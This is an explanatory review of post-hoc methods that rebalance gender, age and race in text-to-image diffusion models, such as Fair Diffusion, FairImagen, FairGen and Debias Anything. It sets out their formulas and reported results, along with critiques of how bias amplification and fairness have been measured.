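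Momentum makes the push larger. If the push had been 0.44 at every warm-up step, ν would have reached about 0.61, so the first push the program applies would be 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.61, or about 0.62. The prediction would then be 1.52. The program subtracts part of this prediction from the grid, and the next step repeats the calculation on the result. Because later predictions depend on the altered grid, a push that affects only a twentieth of the values at each step can still change the whole face.

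The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the denoiser's work because it makes four predictions per step instead of two. A larger guidance scale would also weaken the fair guidance relative to the prompt guidance, since the program multiplies only the prompt guidance by that scale.

Brack and colleagues tested how often such a push succeeds. They generated 250 pictures of "the face of a random person", edited ten facial attributes, and had three people judge each one. For gender, 241 pictures were eligible. At least two judges agreed on 99.2% of these, and the edit succeeded in all the pictures they agreed on. Edits to baldness succeeded less often, at 82%. The researchers had first tried to judge the edits with a classifier that was over 95% accurate on photographs of celebrities, but its accuracy on the generated faces fell below 20% for some attributes.

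### Results for 150 occupations

Friedrich and colleagues generated their 250 pictures per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the prompt "A photo of the face of a" followed by the occupation. They then generated all 37,500 pictures again from the same random noise with fair guidance added, and labelled both sets with FairFace. Because the noise was the same, any difference between two matching pictures comes from the guidance.

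Across all the occupations, the unsteered model's average share of women already fell within Friedrich and colleagues' fair band of 50% plus or minus four points, but this average was misleading because jobs with too many women offset jobs with too many men. They therefore divided the occupations into 64 for which the training data showed mostly women and 86 for which it showed mostly men, and took the median of each group. Both medians lay well outside the band for unsteered Stable Diffusion and inside it for Fair Diffusion. With Fair Diffusion, the shares for all six occupations that the paper presents individually, including firefighter, designer and coach, also fell inside the band.

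Individual occupations can fall far outside the band even when a group's median is inside it, and Friedrich and colleagues report that some variance remained. They suggest that this may reflect the non-binary nature of gender, but chance is a simpler explanation for part of it. The program picks a direction at random for each picture, so even perfect steering would leave about 30 of the 150 occupations outside the band. Steering exactly 125 pictures per occupation in each direction would remove this source of variation.

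The clearest outlier was "dishwasher", for which Stable Diffusion often drew the appliance. A search of the training data for "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" also returned mostly machines. Fair guidance changes the gender of a person the model is already drawing, so it can't correct a prompt that produces something other than a person.

The journal version repeated the gender experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, on DeepFloyd IF, which denoises pixels directly, and on Paella, which assembles pictures from a fixed set of codes. The gender split became more even on all three. Friedrich and colleagues also tried rewording the firefighter prompt in two ways. In one they specified "a female firefighter", and in the other they added that anyone can be a firefighter irrespective of gender. Both rewordings altered much more of the picture than Fair Diffusion did and sometimes failed to change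 the gender. This comparison is based on a handful of pictures, with no count of successes.

The neutral prompt "A photo of a person" appears in the paper only in an illustration, where fair guidance made the people pictured look older. In another illustration, adding ethnic descriptions such as "Asian" or "African" to "A photo of a woman" changed hair, lips and the shape of the nose and chin together. In a third, steering "A photo of a happy couple" towards "homosexual" often produced two men, and getting two women required the word "lesbian". The steering words therefore have defaults of their own, and a program that balances one attribute can skew another.

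### Three age groups

In the journal version, Friedrich and colleagues also applied the method to age, to show that it can handle more than two groups. They divided apparent age into 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 or over, and gave each group a one-in-three chance of being selected. For the youngest group, the program steered towards "child, young person" and away from "middle-aged person" and "old person". The other groups had corresponding instructions. Unsteered Stable Diffusion generated mostly people aged 20 to 39. With fair guidance, each group's share across the 150 occupations was within four percentage points of 33%.

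The age result is less reliable than the gender result because FairFace classifies age less accurately than gender. Using three broad age groups helps, since an error matters only if it puts someone in the wrong group. The target of equal thirds is a larger problem, because it requires a third of all dentists and engineers to look younger than 20. The experiment shows that apparent age can be controlled, but few people would call the resulting proportions fair.

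### Weaker instructions

The method's success depends on how the user words the steering descriptions. Friedrich and colleagues compared five wordings, shown here for a draw of "female".

| Steer away from | Steer towards | Both group medians within the band? |
|---|---|---|
| "male person" | "female person" | Yes |
| nothing | "female person" | No |
| "male person, female person" | "female person" | No |
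| "gender" | "female gender" | No |
| "female person, male person, non-binary person" | "female person" | No |

All five versions gave a more even split than unsteered Stable Diffusion. Steering towards a group helped considerably on its own, and adding a push away from its opposite helped further. In the versions that name the desired group on both sides, the pushes towards and away from "female person" partly cancel out. For the version that uses "gender", Friedrich and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion has learned little about what the word means. They also kept the settings low to preserve the pictures, so stronger steering might have improved some of the weaker versions. Some apparent failures could be measurement errors, since FairFace is less reliable on faces that look ambiguous.

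Friedrich and colleagues describe instructions about non-binary gender as fragile, but the version in the table was not set up to draw non-binary people. "Non-binary person" was among the descriptions it steered away from, and FairFace could not have classified anyone as non-binary anyway. Friedrich and colleagues argue that Fair Diffusion could in principle handle more than two genders, and they cite the age test as support. That test shows that the draw can handle three groups, but the denoiser must also have learned a usable difference between the descriptions, and nobody has measured whether it has done so for non-binary people.

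### The audit of data, encoder and pictures

Besides changing the output, Friedrich and colleagues looked for gender bias in the training data, CLIP and the unsteered pictures. This audit is relevant to Balestri's criticism, though it concerned occupations and not "a person".

The training data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. To find pictures of people at work, Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to compare each picture with the prompt for each occupation and kept those with a similarity above 0.27. They labelled the resulting 1.83 million pictures with FairFace. Women were more common in caregiving and the arts, and less common in science and engineering. Only about 5% of the occupations were close to balanced.

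For CLIP, they used an association test. For each photograph w of a man or a woman, they calculated

s(w, A, B) = mean similarity to pictures in A − mean similarity to pictures in B

where A and B are sets of pictures on contrasting themes, such as science and the arts. The effect size d is the gap between the average scores of men and women, measured in standard deviations. It was 0.63 for science against the arts, 0.57 for engineering against caregiving, and 0.58 for career against family, with 40 photographs of each gender. In each case CLIP placed the men closer to the stereotypically male theme.

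Friedrich and colleagues found that the effect sizes rose to between 0.99 and 1.57 when they compared white men with Black women, and concluded that skin colour amplifies the gender bias. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only three photographs. Six photographs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a single split corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. Two of the three comparisons had that p-value, and the third had a p-value of 0.1.

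The association test used only vectors that CLIP's image network produced from photographs. Friedrich and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion doesn't use this network, but they still name CLIP as a source of the difference between the training data and the generated pictures. Because CLIP places pictures and captions in one space, a bias among its picture vectors is likely to have a similar counterpart among its text vectors. But the test doesn't measure the text vectors, and it can't show that they affect what the denoiser draws.

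Friedrich and colleagues compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in the training pictures. The generated share was further from an even split for 56% of the occupations (amplification), within four points of the training share for 22% (reflection), and closer to an even split for 22% (mitigation). For example, the share for "coach" was nearly the same in both sets, the share for "designer" was closer to even in the generated pictures, and the majority gender for "aide" switched.

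Chance can't account for the result. With 250 generated pictures per occupation, random variation would push some shares out of the four-point range, but about equally in both directions. The use of CLIP for the search doesn't obviously explain it either. If a CLIP search for firefighters returns too many men, the comparison will overstate the share of men in the training pictures and so understate amplification.

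### Does Stable Diffusion amplify bias?

A model that learns to imitate its training data has no evident reason to exaggerate that data's imbalances. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated why Stable Diffusion seems to do so. They generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and compared them with LAION pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then

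amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the training pictures for "engineer" but 10% of the generated ones. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

But on average, 59.5% of the captions in this comparison stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women appeared in 40% of the engineer pictures whose captions mentioned gender and in 10% of those whose captions didn't, the same share as in the generated pictures. When the comparison uses only captions that omit gender, as the prompts do, the amplification for engineers is zero.

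Seshadri and colleagues then narrowed the comparison by removing captions with gender words and selecting, for each occupation, the 500 captions worded most like the prompt. The table shows the remaining amplification in percentage points. Its second column gives results for the same model and prompt as in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment.

| Training captions used | Version 1.5, "A photo of the face of…" | Version 1.5, four prompts | Version 1.4, four prompts |
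|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 10.87 | 12.07 | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | 6.76 | 7.97 | 8.66 |
| Closest in wording to the prompt | 4.01 | 6.01 | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording, without gender words | 1.55 | 3.59 | 4.35 |

Using the training captions as prompts removed the mismatch altogether, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates how much the model amplifies bias, because many of the captions state a gender and Stable Diffusion followed such captions 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, average amplification was 2.05 points, a more informative figure that is still small.

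Most of the apparent amplification disappears once the captions resemble the prompts, but some remains unexplained. The amount depends on the prompt, and for "A portrait photo of" an occupation it was still 7 to 9 points after both corrections. The averages also leave out every occupation that leaned one way in the training data and the other way in the generated pictures, as "aide" did in Friedrich and colleagues' study.

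This undercuts the usual reading of the 56% figure, although Seshadri and colleagues did not recalculate it. Friedrich and colleagues chose their training pictures by appearance, not caption, so their reference set could include many pictures captioned "female firefighter". Their finding still shows that someone who asks for an engineer sees a smaller share of women than the training pictures of engineers contain. But it is poor evidence that training or generation exaggerates the associations between captions and pictures in the training data. Stable Diffusion seems mainly to have learned what kind of person people imagine and photograph when they write "engineer" with no further description.

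The stronger reading still appears in recent work. Smith and colleagues use the drop from 25% to 10% for engineers as their example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues used the captions to explain this same case. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) states that models typically exaggerate the skew in their data.

The effect of the captions has not been separated from two other possible causes, CLIP and the guidance scale. Seshadri and colleagues could not isolate CLIP's contribution because its training data is not public. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured the share of women for 33 occupations at five guidance scales and found that the share changed with the scale, mainly at the low end. A model can therefore look more or less biased than its data depending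 on a setting the user controls. *Efficient Fairness Auditing* warns that a fairness method that works at one scale may not work at another, and Friedrich and colleagues' results for Fair Diffusion do not cover a range of scales.

### What the method does not make fair

Friedrich and colleagues say in their discussion that the model is fair only in its output, and only by the standard of statistical parity. They call Fair Diffusion "a way to control unfair models to increase fairness", and say it does not make the model itself entirely fair. The training data keeps its imbalances, and they think developers may eventually have to debias every component.

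The standard also requires that someone can name, define and measure each attribute and separate it from the others. To steer the model, a user must also be able to describe the attribute in words or pictures that the model can use. The lookup table has no entries for imbalances that nobody has noticed.

The user chooses the proportions, and Friedrich and colleagues recommend no particular target. They suggest that a user might copy a country's employment statistics, or show a larger share of women in a job than it currently has, for example in a recruitment advertisement. They also warn that a malicious user could use the same control to make the pictures less diverse. If the probability of selecting "female" were set to zero, fair guidance would steer every firefighter towards "male person".

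## Other ways to change the proportions, by where they act

Fair Diffusion steers the noise predictions. Other methods change the prompt, its embedding or the activations inside the denoiser, so they can be sorted by where they act along the path from text to picture that Smith and colleagues describe in their survey. They also differ in what a user must supply before generating pictures (a list of groups, a target distribution, sample prompts) and in whether they measure anything inside the model or only alter it.

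### What counts as post-hoc

An intervention is post-hoc if it leaves the original model's training data and weights unchanged, so a method can train a separate network and still qualify. Unified Concept Editing trains nothing but doesn't qualify, because it uses a formula to calculate new weights for the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoiser.

Researchers classify the same methods differently. In *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) train a small network that sits after the text encoder, and call their method post-processing. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) list Fair Mapping under fine-tuning, and Fair Diffusion under both prompt-based and post-hoc methods. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *FairGen* that their method needs no retraining, but d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) list it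 in *Debias Anything* as retraining the generator.

| Method | Trains anything? | Changes the model's weights? | Post-hoc? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | No | No | Yes |
| Fair Mapping | Yes, a network after the text encoder | No | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues' FairGen | Yes, a small adapter for each group | Yes, for one picture at a time | Borderline |
| Unified Concept Editing | No | Yes, by formula | No |
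| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |

Jiang and colleagues' method is a hard case because the same calculation has two descriptions. A cross-attention layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. An adapter consists of two short lists of numbers, p and q, and changes the result to

Wx + (qᵀx)p = (W + pqᵀ)x

The left side describes an addition to the layer's output, and the right side a change to its weights. Fair Mapping is ambiguous in the same way. If all its layers are linear, they are equivalent to a single matrix M, and a cross-attention layer that computes W(Mf) from an embedding f gives the same result as one with weights WM applied to f.

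In practice, a method is post-hoc if the released weights remain available, so that a user can switch the intervention off or change its target for the next picture. Jiang and colleagues' adapters meet this criterion even though their published formula updates W, so the algebra alone isn't enough to identify post-hoc methods.

### Words added to the prompt

The simplest intervention adds words to the prompt. In 2022, Bansal, Yin and colleagues studied how well image generators understand ethical instructions written in ordinary language. Fu and colleagues later compared such an instruction, "Please avoid gender bias", with prompts that named a group outright. They used Stable Diffusion 3 and 100 occupations, drew 12 pictures per prompt, and scored the DeepFace labels with

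fairness = 1 − Σ|p_i − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

where p_i is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. A score of 1 means equal shares, and 0 means that only one group appeared. For two groups, the score translates directly into an average split. The unmodified model scored 0.167, equivalent to 92/8. The instruction raised the score to 0.292, or 85/15, and naming the groups raised it to 0.732, or 63/37.

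The instruction has a weak effect because the model generates each picture from its own noise, with no record of the others, and "avoid gender bias" doesn't specify whom to draw in any one of them. Naming a group does specify this, but the score still fell short. Fu and colleagues divided the prompts evenly between the groups, so the score would have been 1 if the model had followed every prompt and DeepFace had labelled every picture correctly. If every prompt for a man worked, only about 73% of the prompts for a woman produced a picture that DeepFace labelled female. DeepFace's labelling errors may account for some of the shortfall.

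The score also penalises methods that choose the gender in each picture at random. A generator that picked men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.77 with 12 pictures per prompt, because small samples rarely split evenly.

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, had a language model list the attributes that a prompt leaves open. The program draws one value at random for each attribute and adds it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". Sakurai and Sato derive this as a form of guidance on the denoising steps. They write the distribution of pictures x for a prompt y as a mixture over the values z of an attribute:

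p(x | y) = Σ_z p(x | z, y) × p(z | y)

To turn this into a rule for each denoising step, FairT2I assumes that a picture gives no information about z beyond what the prompt gives. This is clearly false when z is gender, since a half-finished picture of a woman reveals a good deal about it. The error does no harm because the program draws z once, keeps it throughout, and generates a picture to match, which is a correct way to sample from the mixture even without the assumption. In practice, FairT2I edits the prompt.

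A temperature T sets the target distribution:

p(z | y) = exp(s(y, z) / T) / Σ_z′ exp(s(y, z′) / T)

If s is the logarithm of each group's share in employment statistics, T = 1 reproduces those statistics and a higher T brings the shares closer to equal. For a job in which 30% of workers are women, the target would be 30% at T = 1, about 40% at T = 2, and close to 50% at very high temperatures. Sakurai and Sato used equal shares in their experiments.

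Sakurai and Sato tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty people rated sets of nine pictures from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average rating for diversity rose from 2.79 to 3.92 with GPT-4o and 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3, while the rating for following the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 and 3.93, respectively. They also matched pictures to the most similar ones in a reference set generated from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender. The share of CEO pictures matched to "White man" or "Caucasian man" fell from 86% to 24% with GPT-4o. A match to a label such as "Black non-binary" means only that the picture resembles what the generator produces for those words.

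Letting a language model choose the groups can go wrong, as the results for nurses show. The five most common matches for nurses made up 95% of the pictures without the method and 94% with DeepSeek-V3, and all five were women in both cases. Because the share of women barely changed, the list of groups is a likelier cause than the overcorrection Sakurai and Sato describe. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" for 21 of the 131 occupations and only "female" for 14, so the random draw for those jobs had only one possible outcome. If nurse was among the 14, the language model had reintroduced the stereotype before the prompt reached the image generator.

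*DebiasPI* (2025) repeatedly revises the prompt to bring a series of pictures closer to a target distribution. Its results depend on whether the generator can draw the requested attribute, such as a particular skin tone, and on how reliably a classifier or the model itself can identify it. Prompt-based methods work without access to the model's internals, so they can be used with commercial services but don't measure anything inside the model.

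### Moving the prompt embedding

The next place to intervene is the prompt embedding. Fair Mapping is unusual because Li and colleagues measured it before they changed it. For each occupation, they encoded a neutral prompt, such as "an image of a doctor", and versions that named a group. They then calculated

language bias towards group j = (average distance to all groups) − (distance to group j)

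A positive value means that the neutral embedding is closer to that group's embedding than to the other groups' embeddings on average. For example, the neutral embedding of "aerospace engineer" was closer to the male version. Li and colleagues also average the values over the groups to get an overall value for each occupation, but this average is always zero, so only the values for individual groups are informative. When they plotted these values against the genders in the generated pictures, most occupations leaned male on both measures. They concluded that bias in the text embeddings is one of the direct causes of bias in the pictures, although a correlation alone can't show that.

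The intervention is a stronger test of the claim. Li and colleagues train an eight-layer linear network that turns each embedding f into a new embedding v, with the loss

L = L_text + 0.1 × L_fair

L_text keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. L_fair is the standard deviation of the distances from the neutral embedding to the group embeddings, so it is zero when the neutral embedding is equally far from all of them. At inference, a detector routes prompts that already name a group around the network.

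After training, the language bias for most occupations was close to zero, but the pictures changed much less. Li and colleagues measure gender bias in the pictures as the distance from an even split. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this measure fell from 0.447 to 0.363 for 150 occupations, or roughly from 95/5 to 86/14. For 20 emotion words, such as "confident", it fell from 0.465 to 0.211, or roughly from 97/3 to 71/29. A neutral embedding can therefore be nearly equidistant from the male and female versions while the pictures remain heavily one-sided. Either embedding distance is a poor measure of how the denoiser uses an embedding, or much of the imbalance arises in the denoiser itself.

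In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a network trained with L_text alone, and so only to reproduce its input, still lowered the occupational measure to 0.403. This accounted for about half of the improvement, perhaps because imperfect copying blurs the embedding. But the method is fast, taking 434 seconds to generate 100 pictures, compared with 424 for plain Stable Diffusion and 1,463 for Fair Diffusion.

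FairImagen removes group information instead of balancing distances. Fu and colleagues start with a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and use them to find the directions in which the groups' embeddings differ. Their tool is Fair PCA, a variant of principal component analysis, which summarises data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. It chooses a matrix P that minimises

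−Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

The first term rewards P for keeping the variation in the prompts, which Σ describes. The second penalises P for keeping components along the groups' average embeddings, the rows of B. The method then replaces each new prompt embedding with its projection, PPᵀ times the original. In a toy case where each embedding has two numbers, the first separating men from women and the second describing the job, a "firefighter" embedding of (0.8, 2) would become (0, 2).

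The program then adds group information back at random. It shifts the projected embedding along one group's direction, by a distance drawn from those found in that group's labelled prompts. Fu and colleagues added this step because faces generated without it looked too neutral. For example, a firefighter had a beard only when the random shift was included.

This random shift was essential. In a smaller test, FairImagen scored 0.455 for gender fairness with the shift. When Fu and colleagues kept the projection but replaced the shift with undirected noise, it scored 0.167. Without the projection, it scored 0.136. Removing gender from the prompt embedding thus did little to balance the pictures, since the denoiser still had to generate a person and mostly generated men. Fair Mapping's results also suggest this.

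Fu and colleagues also varied the size of the shift for "firefighter". Moving one way produced men and moving far enough the other way produced women, but the balance point lay somewhat on the female side of zero. They attribute this to their labelled prompts, which were mostly about men. The experiment can't distinguish that explanation from a male default in the denoiser, which would have the same effect.

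In the main test, FairImagen raised gender fairness from 0.167 to 0.560, equivalent to a 72/28 split, and race fairness from 0.193 to 0.389. Picture quality fell from 0.574 to 0.541 on one measure. For age fairness, FairImagen scored 0.412, well above the 0.21 for prompts that named an age group, although Fu and colleagues treat such prompts as an upper bound on what any method can achieve.

FairImagen also continued to draw mostly men for "the Pope" and "a middle ages blacksmith", whereas naming groups in the prompt produced some women. Fu and colleagues count this as a strength, but the method has no information about history. It leaves these pictures mostly male because the prompts are strongly associated with men, and some occupational stereotypes may be just as strong.

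Both methods apply their transformation before denoising begins. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, keep adjusting the embedding while the picture forms. At selected steps, the program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy grid and uses CLIP to compare it with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then changes the embedding to reduce

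L_attr = −log [exp(s_target / τ) / (exp(s_target / τ) + exp(s_opp / τ))]

where s_target and s_opp are the similarities to the wanted and unwanted descriptions, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Two further terms keep the picture close to the original prompt and limit how far the embedding can move.

Kim and colleagues measured the discrepancy, the straight-line distance between the actual and target distributions. For two groups, it equals √2 times the gap between one group's share and its target. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with six professions, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.54 to 0.13, which corresponds roughly to a change from an 88/12 split to 59/41. The user must name the groups and the target. The method uses CLIP to assess the unfinished picture, so it also depends on CLIP's associations with "a male person". It doesn't measure how the diffusion model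 itself represents people.

### Noise predictions and a memory of past pictures

Fair Diffusion uses the same steering descriptions, such as "female person", for every prompt that matches an entry in its table. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, a different method from Jiang and colleagues' of the same name, write new ones for each prompt. For "A computer programmer works hard in office", a language model produces one version with a woman and one with a man. The denoiser makes a prediction for each, and the program combines their difference with the ordinary prediction:

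ε_new = γ × ε(prompt) + (1 − γ) × I × [ε(version 1) − ε(version 2)]

The variable I is +1 or −1 and determines the direction. Kang and colleagues trained the language model in two stages. It first learned to edit prompts in the right format, then to prefer edits that had produced balanced, good-quality pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.

One method uses a record of past pictures. The program groups similar prompts and stores each group's output proportions. If earlier prompts about programmers produced too many men, it steers the next picture towards a woman. This avoids the chance variation in Fair Diffusion's random draws. However, the record reduces users' privacy because it stores embeddings of their prompts.

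Kang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, many of which describe whole scenes in areas such as healthcare and finance. The table shows their bias scores for gender, where lower is better.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.730 |
| Group words in the prompt | 0.508 | 0.483 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.339 | 0.302 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.714 | 0.452 |
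| Kang and colleagues' FairGen | 0.231 | 0.267 |

These scores can't be converted into proportions. Kang and colleagues define the score as the average gap between a group's share and its target, which can't exceed 0.5 when the target is 50%, yet several reported scores do. At best, the scores rank the methods, and two features of the test favor FairGen. Its language model was trained on other prompts from the same benchmark, and each score is based on only ten pictures per prompt. By the published formula, a method that steers perfectly but picks the group at random for each picture would still have an average gap of about 0.12 with ten pictures, while one that keeps a record of past pictures, as FairGen does, could reduce the gap to zero.

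Fair Diffusion barely changed Stable Diffusion 2's bias score on these complex prompts, though it cut the score by 34.5% on simpler prompts about occupations. Kang and colleagues conclude that the method works poorly on complex prompts. But it cut Stable Diffusion XL's score on the complex prompts by 38%, so the weakness may depend on the model.

Kang and colleagues also tested when to steer. Guidance in the first quarter of the steps gave a bias score of 0.496, compared with 0.231 in the middle and 0.276 in the last quarter. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that early changes reshape the whole picture and late ones mostly affect details. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues' guidance stops, so the original prompt can undo its effect in the remaining steps, whereas Kim and colleagues' altered embedding stays in place until the end. Late guidance may score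 well because details such as hair or makeup are enough to change a gender label.

### Doing without labels or a list of groups

All the methods described so far need a person or a language model to name the groups. In *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025) try to find the groups automatically. Their method, SelfDebias, uses the activations at the narrowest point of the denoiser, often called the h-space, where earlier work had found information about gender, age and type of object.

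They first generated 2,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the prompt "A face of a person" and sorted the activations into two clusters. The clusters did not correspond to the gender labels that CLIP gave the finished pictures. The activations may still contain information about gender, because clustering picks out the largest differences, which could be in something else, such as pose or lighting.

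Vardhana and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the CLIP embedding of the finished picture from the activations, and clustered its predictions instead. Two clusters now lined up with gender. During generation, the program estimates how a batch of pictures is spread across the clusters, calculates how far that spread P is from the target U, and changes the activations to reduce

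KL(P ‖ U) = Σ_j P_j × log(P_j / U_j)

With two clusters, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.317 to 0.009. In one set of example pictures, the share of men rose from 22% to 44%. With more clusters, the discrepancy fell from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age, but FID worsened from 72 to 87.

Clusters from the generic prompt "a photo of a person" also reduced gender imbalance for occupations. On a scale where 0 means an even gender split, the deviation fell from 0.86 to 0.06 for "librarian" and from 0.78 to 0.18 for "doctor". Evidently, some of the differences between generic people in this space carry over to librarians and doctors.

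SelfDebias takes no list of groups, but its settings still determine what counts as balanced. The program splits clusters into smaller ones and gives each a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d, the cluster's depth, is the number of splits that produced it. One cluster at depth 1 and two at depth 2 would have targets of 43%, 29% and 29%. These targets come from the clustering procedure and don't correspond to any moral standard. The clusters also don't have to match any category people recognise. In one example, one cluster held mostly men and another people with darker skin, while two others were mixed.

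Vardhana and colleagues also tried prompts with no obvious groups to balance. For "a peaceful moment", the number of pictures without people fell from 20 to 16 out of 32, which could easily be chance.

Debias Anything also reads the denoiser's activations, but it does need the groups. The user describes them in sentences, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and supplies no labelled pictures. D'Audiffret and colleagues train one adapter per generator to predict, from the activations, how SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, would embed the finished picture. The same adapter then works for any attribute. Each group's direction Δ_k runs from the embedding of a neutral sentence to that of the group's sentence, and an unfinished picture's score for the group is

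S_k = m · Δ_k

where m is the predicted embedding. The program assigns the pictures in a batch to groups so that the quotas are met and the total score is as high as possible, then pushes each picture towards its assigned group.

Suppose four unfinished pictures have scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05 in the female direction, where a positive score means the picture is likely to show a woman. With a 50/50 target, the program pushes the first two towards "woman" and the others towards "man", so only the third has to change. On average, Fair Diffusion's random draws would push two of the four against their existing tendency. But the quotas apply to a batch, so a user who asks for a single picture gets no balancing.

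On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts about occupations, the discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age, and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. For gender, that is roughly a change from a 90/10 split to 64/36. Male nurses remained hard to produce because the model rarely generates them. Steering one attribute could also shift another, as when balancing the share of faces with eyeglasses changed the gender split in a model trained on celebrity faces.

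In another test on celebrity faces, strong steering made every face frontal and centred. To counter this, D'Audiffret and colleagues also steered towards unusual pictures. The program adds noise to its estimate of the finished picture, denoises it again, and checks how much the predicted embedding changes. The embedding barely changes for typical pictures and changes more for unusual ones, so rewarding larger changes preserves some variety.

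Debias Anything is a steering method, but D'Audiffret and colleagues suggest that its adapter could also be used to audit a model's biases without generating and classifying full pictures. They leave this to future work.

### Changing the weights instead

Fine-tuning builds the target into the model's weights. The usual example is the distributional alignment loss, introduced by Shen, Du and colleagues in 2023. During training, the model generates pictures, a classifier labels them, and the loss grows as the distribution of labels moves away from the target. Training passes this error back through the denoising steps and adjusts the weights. Developers must choose the groups, the target and the classifier beforehand, and must train again if they change the target. Kim and colleagues also count Fair Mapping and LightFair, a 2025 method, among the training-based approaches.

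Other researchers' tests show how much depends on that preparation. D'Audiffret and colleagues reproduce published figures in which Shen and colleagues' method reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.050, much further than Debias Anything did, but left the age discrepancy almost unchanged at 0.746. The FID is the same for gender, age and race, at 161.5, which suggests that one fine-tuned model was used for all three. If its training did not include age, little change in the age discrepancy would be expected.

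Jiang and colleagues' adapters lie between fine-tuning and guidance. For each group d, they train an adapter so that the model's prediction for an occupation g matches

ε(g) + η × [ε(d) − ε(g)]

Here ε(g) and ε(d) are the original model's predictions for the occupation and for the group, and η sets the strength of the guidance. The adapter learns to reproduce the effect of this guidance, so generation doesn't need the extra predictions. According to the supplement to Jiang and colleagues' *FairGen*, training took an hour, compared with 4.3 hours for Shen and colleagues' method, and generation was as fast as with the unmodified model.

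Jiang and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 100 occupations with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and reported that the gender discrepancy fell from 0.424 to 0.003. The program chooses an adapter at random for each picture, so even perfect steering would leave an average discrepancy of about 0.06 per occupation. The 0.003 must therefore come from pooling all 10,000 pictures, which lets opposite imbalances cancel. The supplement reports 0.041 for gender in a separate test.

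### What each method needs and what it measures

The table compares the methods by what they require and whether they read the model's internal state. Every method that uses named groups also needs a way to assign each picture a group based on the target proportions, usually a random draw or a quota.

| Method | Acts on | Needed beforehand | Internal measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group words | Prompt | Groups and target | None |
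| FairT2I | Prompt | Target, and a language model to list the groups | None |
| Fair Mapping | Prompt embedding | Groups and training prompts | Distances between prompt embeddings |
| FairImagen | Prompt embedding | Groups and labelled prompts | Directions that separate the groups' prompts |
| Kim and colleagues' method | Prompt embedding during denoising | Groups and target | None; CLIP scores the unfinished picture |
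| Kang and colleagues' FairGen | Noise predictions | Groups, target and training prompts | None; keeps a record of outputs |
| SelfDebias | Denoiser activations | 2,000 sample pictures and clustering settings | Clusters of activations |
| Debias Anything | Denoising steps | Groups in sentences, target and a trained adapter | Attributes predicted from activations |
| Jiang and colleagues' FairGen | Weights, for one picture | Groups, target and trained adapters | None |
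| Shen and colleagues' method | Weights, permanently | Groups, target and a classifier | None |

These methods take measurements in order to steer the model, and none of the measurements describes how the model represents a generic person. Fair Mapping and FairImagen examine only the text embeddings. SelfDebias and Debias Anything look inside the denoiser, but they map what they find into the embedding space of CLIP or SigLIP 2, so the groups they detect partly reflect how those encoders group people.

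The reported improvements can't be used to rank the methods across papers, because even a single method's results vary widely. Fair Diffusion brought both groups of occupations in Friedrich and colleagues' study into the fair band. It reduced Kang and colleagues' bias score by 3% to 38%, depending on the prompts and the model. In figures that Vardhana and colleagues took from earlier work, it reduced the discrepancy for faces by 28%, from 0.317 to 0.227. The prompts, models, classifiers, settings and measures all differed.

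## What a corrected proportion does and does not achieve

The post-hoc methods differ in how close they get to a target, but none requires retraining the image generator. Friedrich and colleagues argue that this matters because people disagree about what is fair. Anyone who corrected the training data instead would need a separate dataset and model for each definition of fairness. With a post-hoc method, the same model can produce a 50/50 split for one user, a 70/30 split for another and a split that matches a country's employment statistics for a third. Post-hoc methods also give users some of the control otherwise held by the few organisations with enough computing power to train such models.

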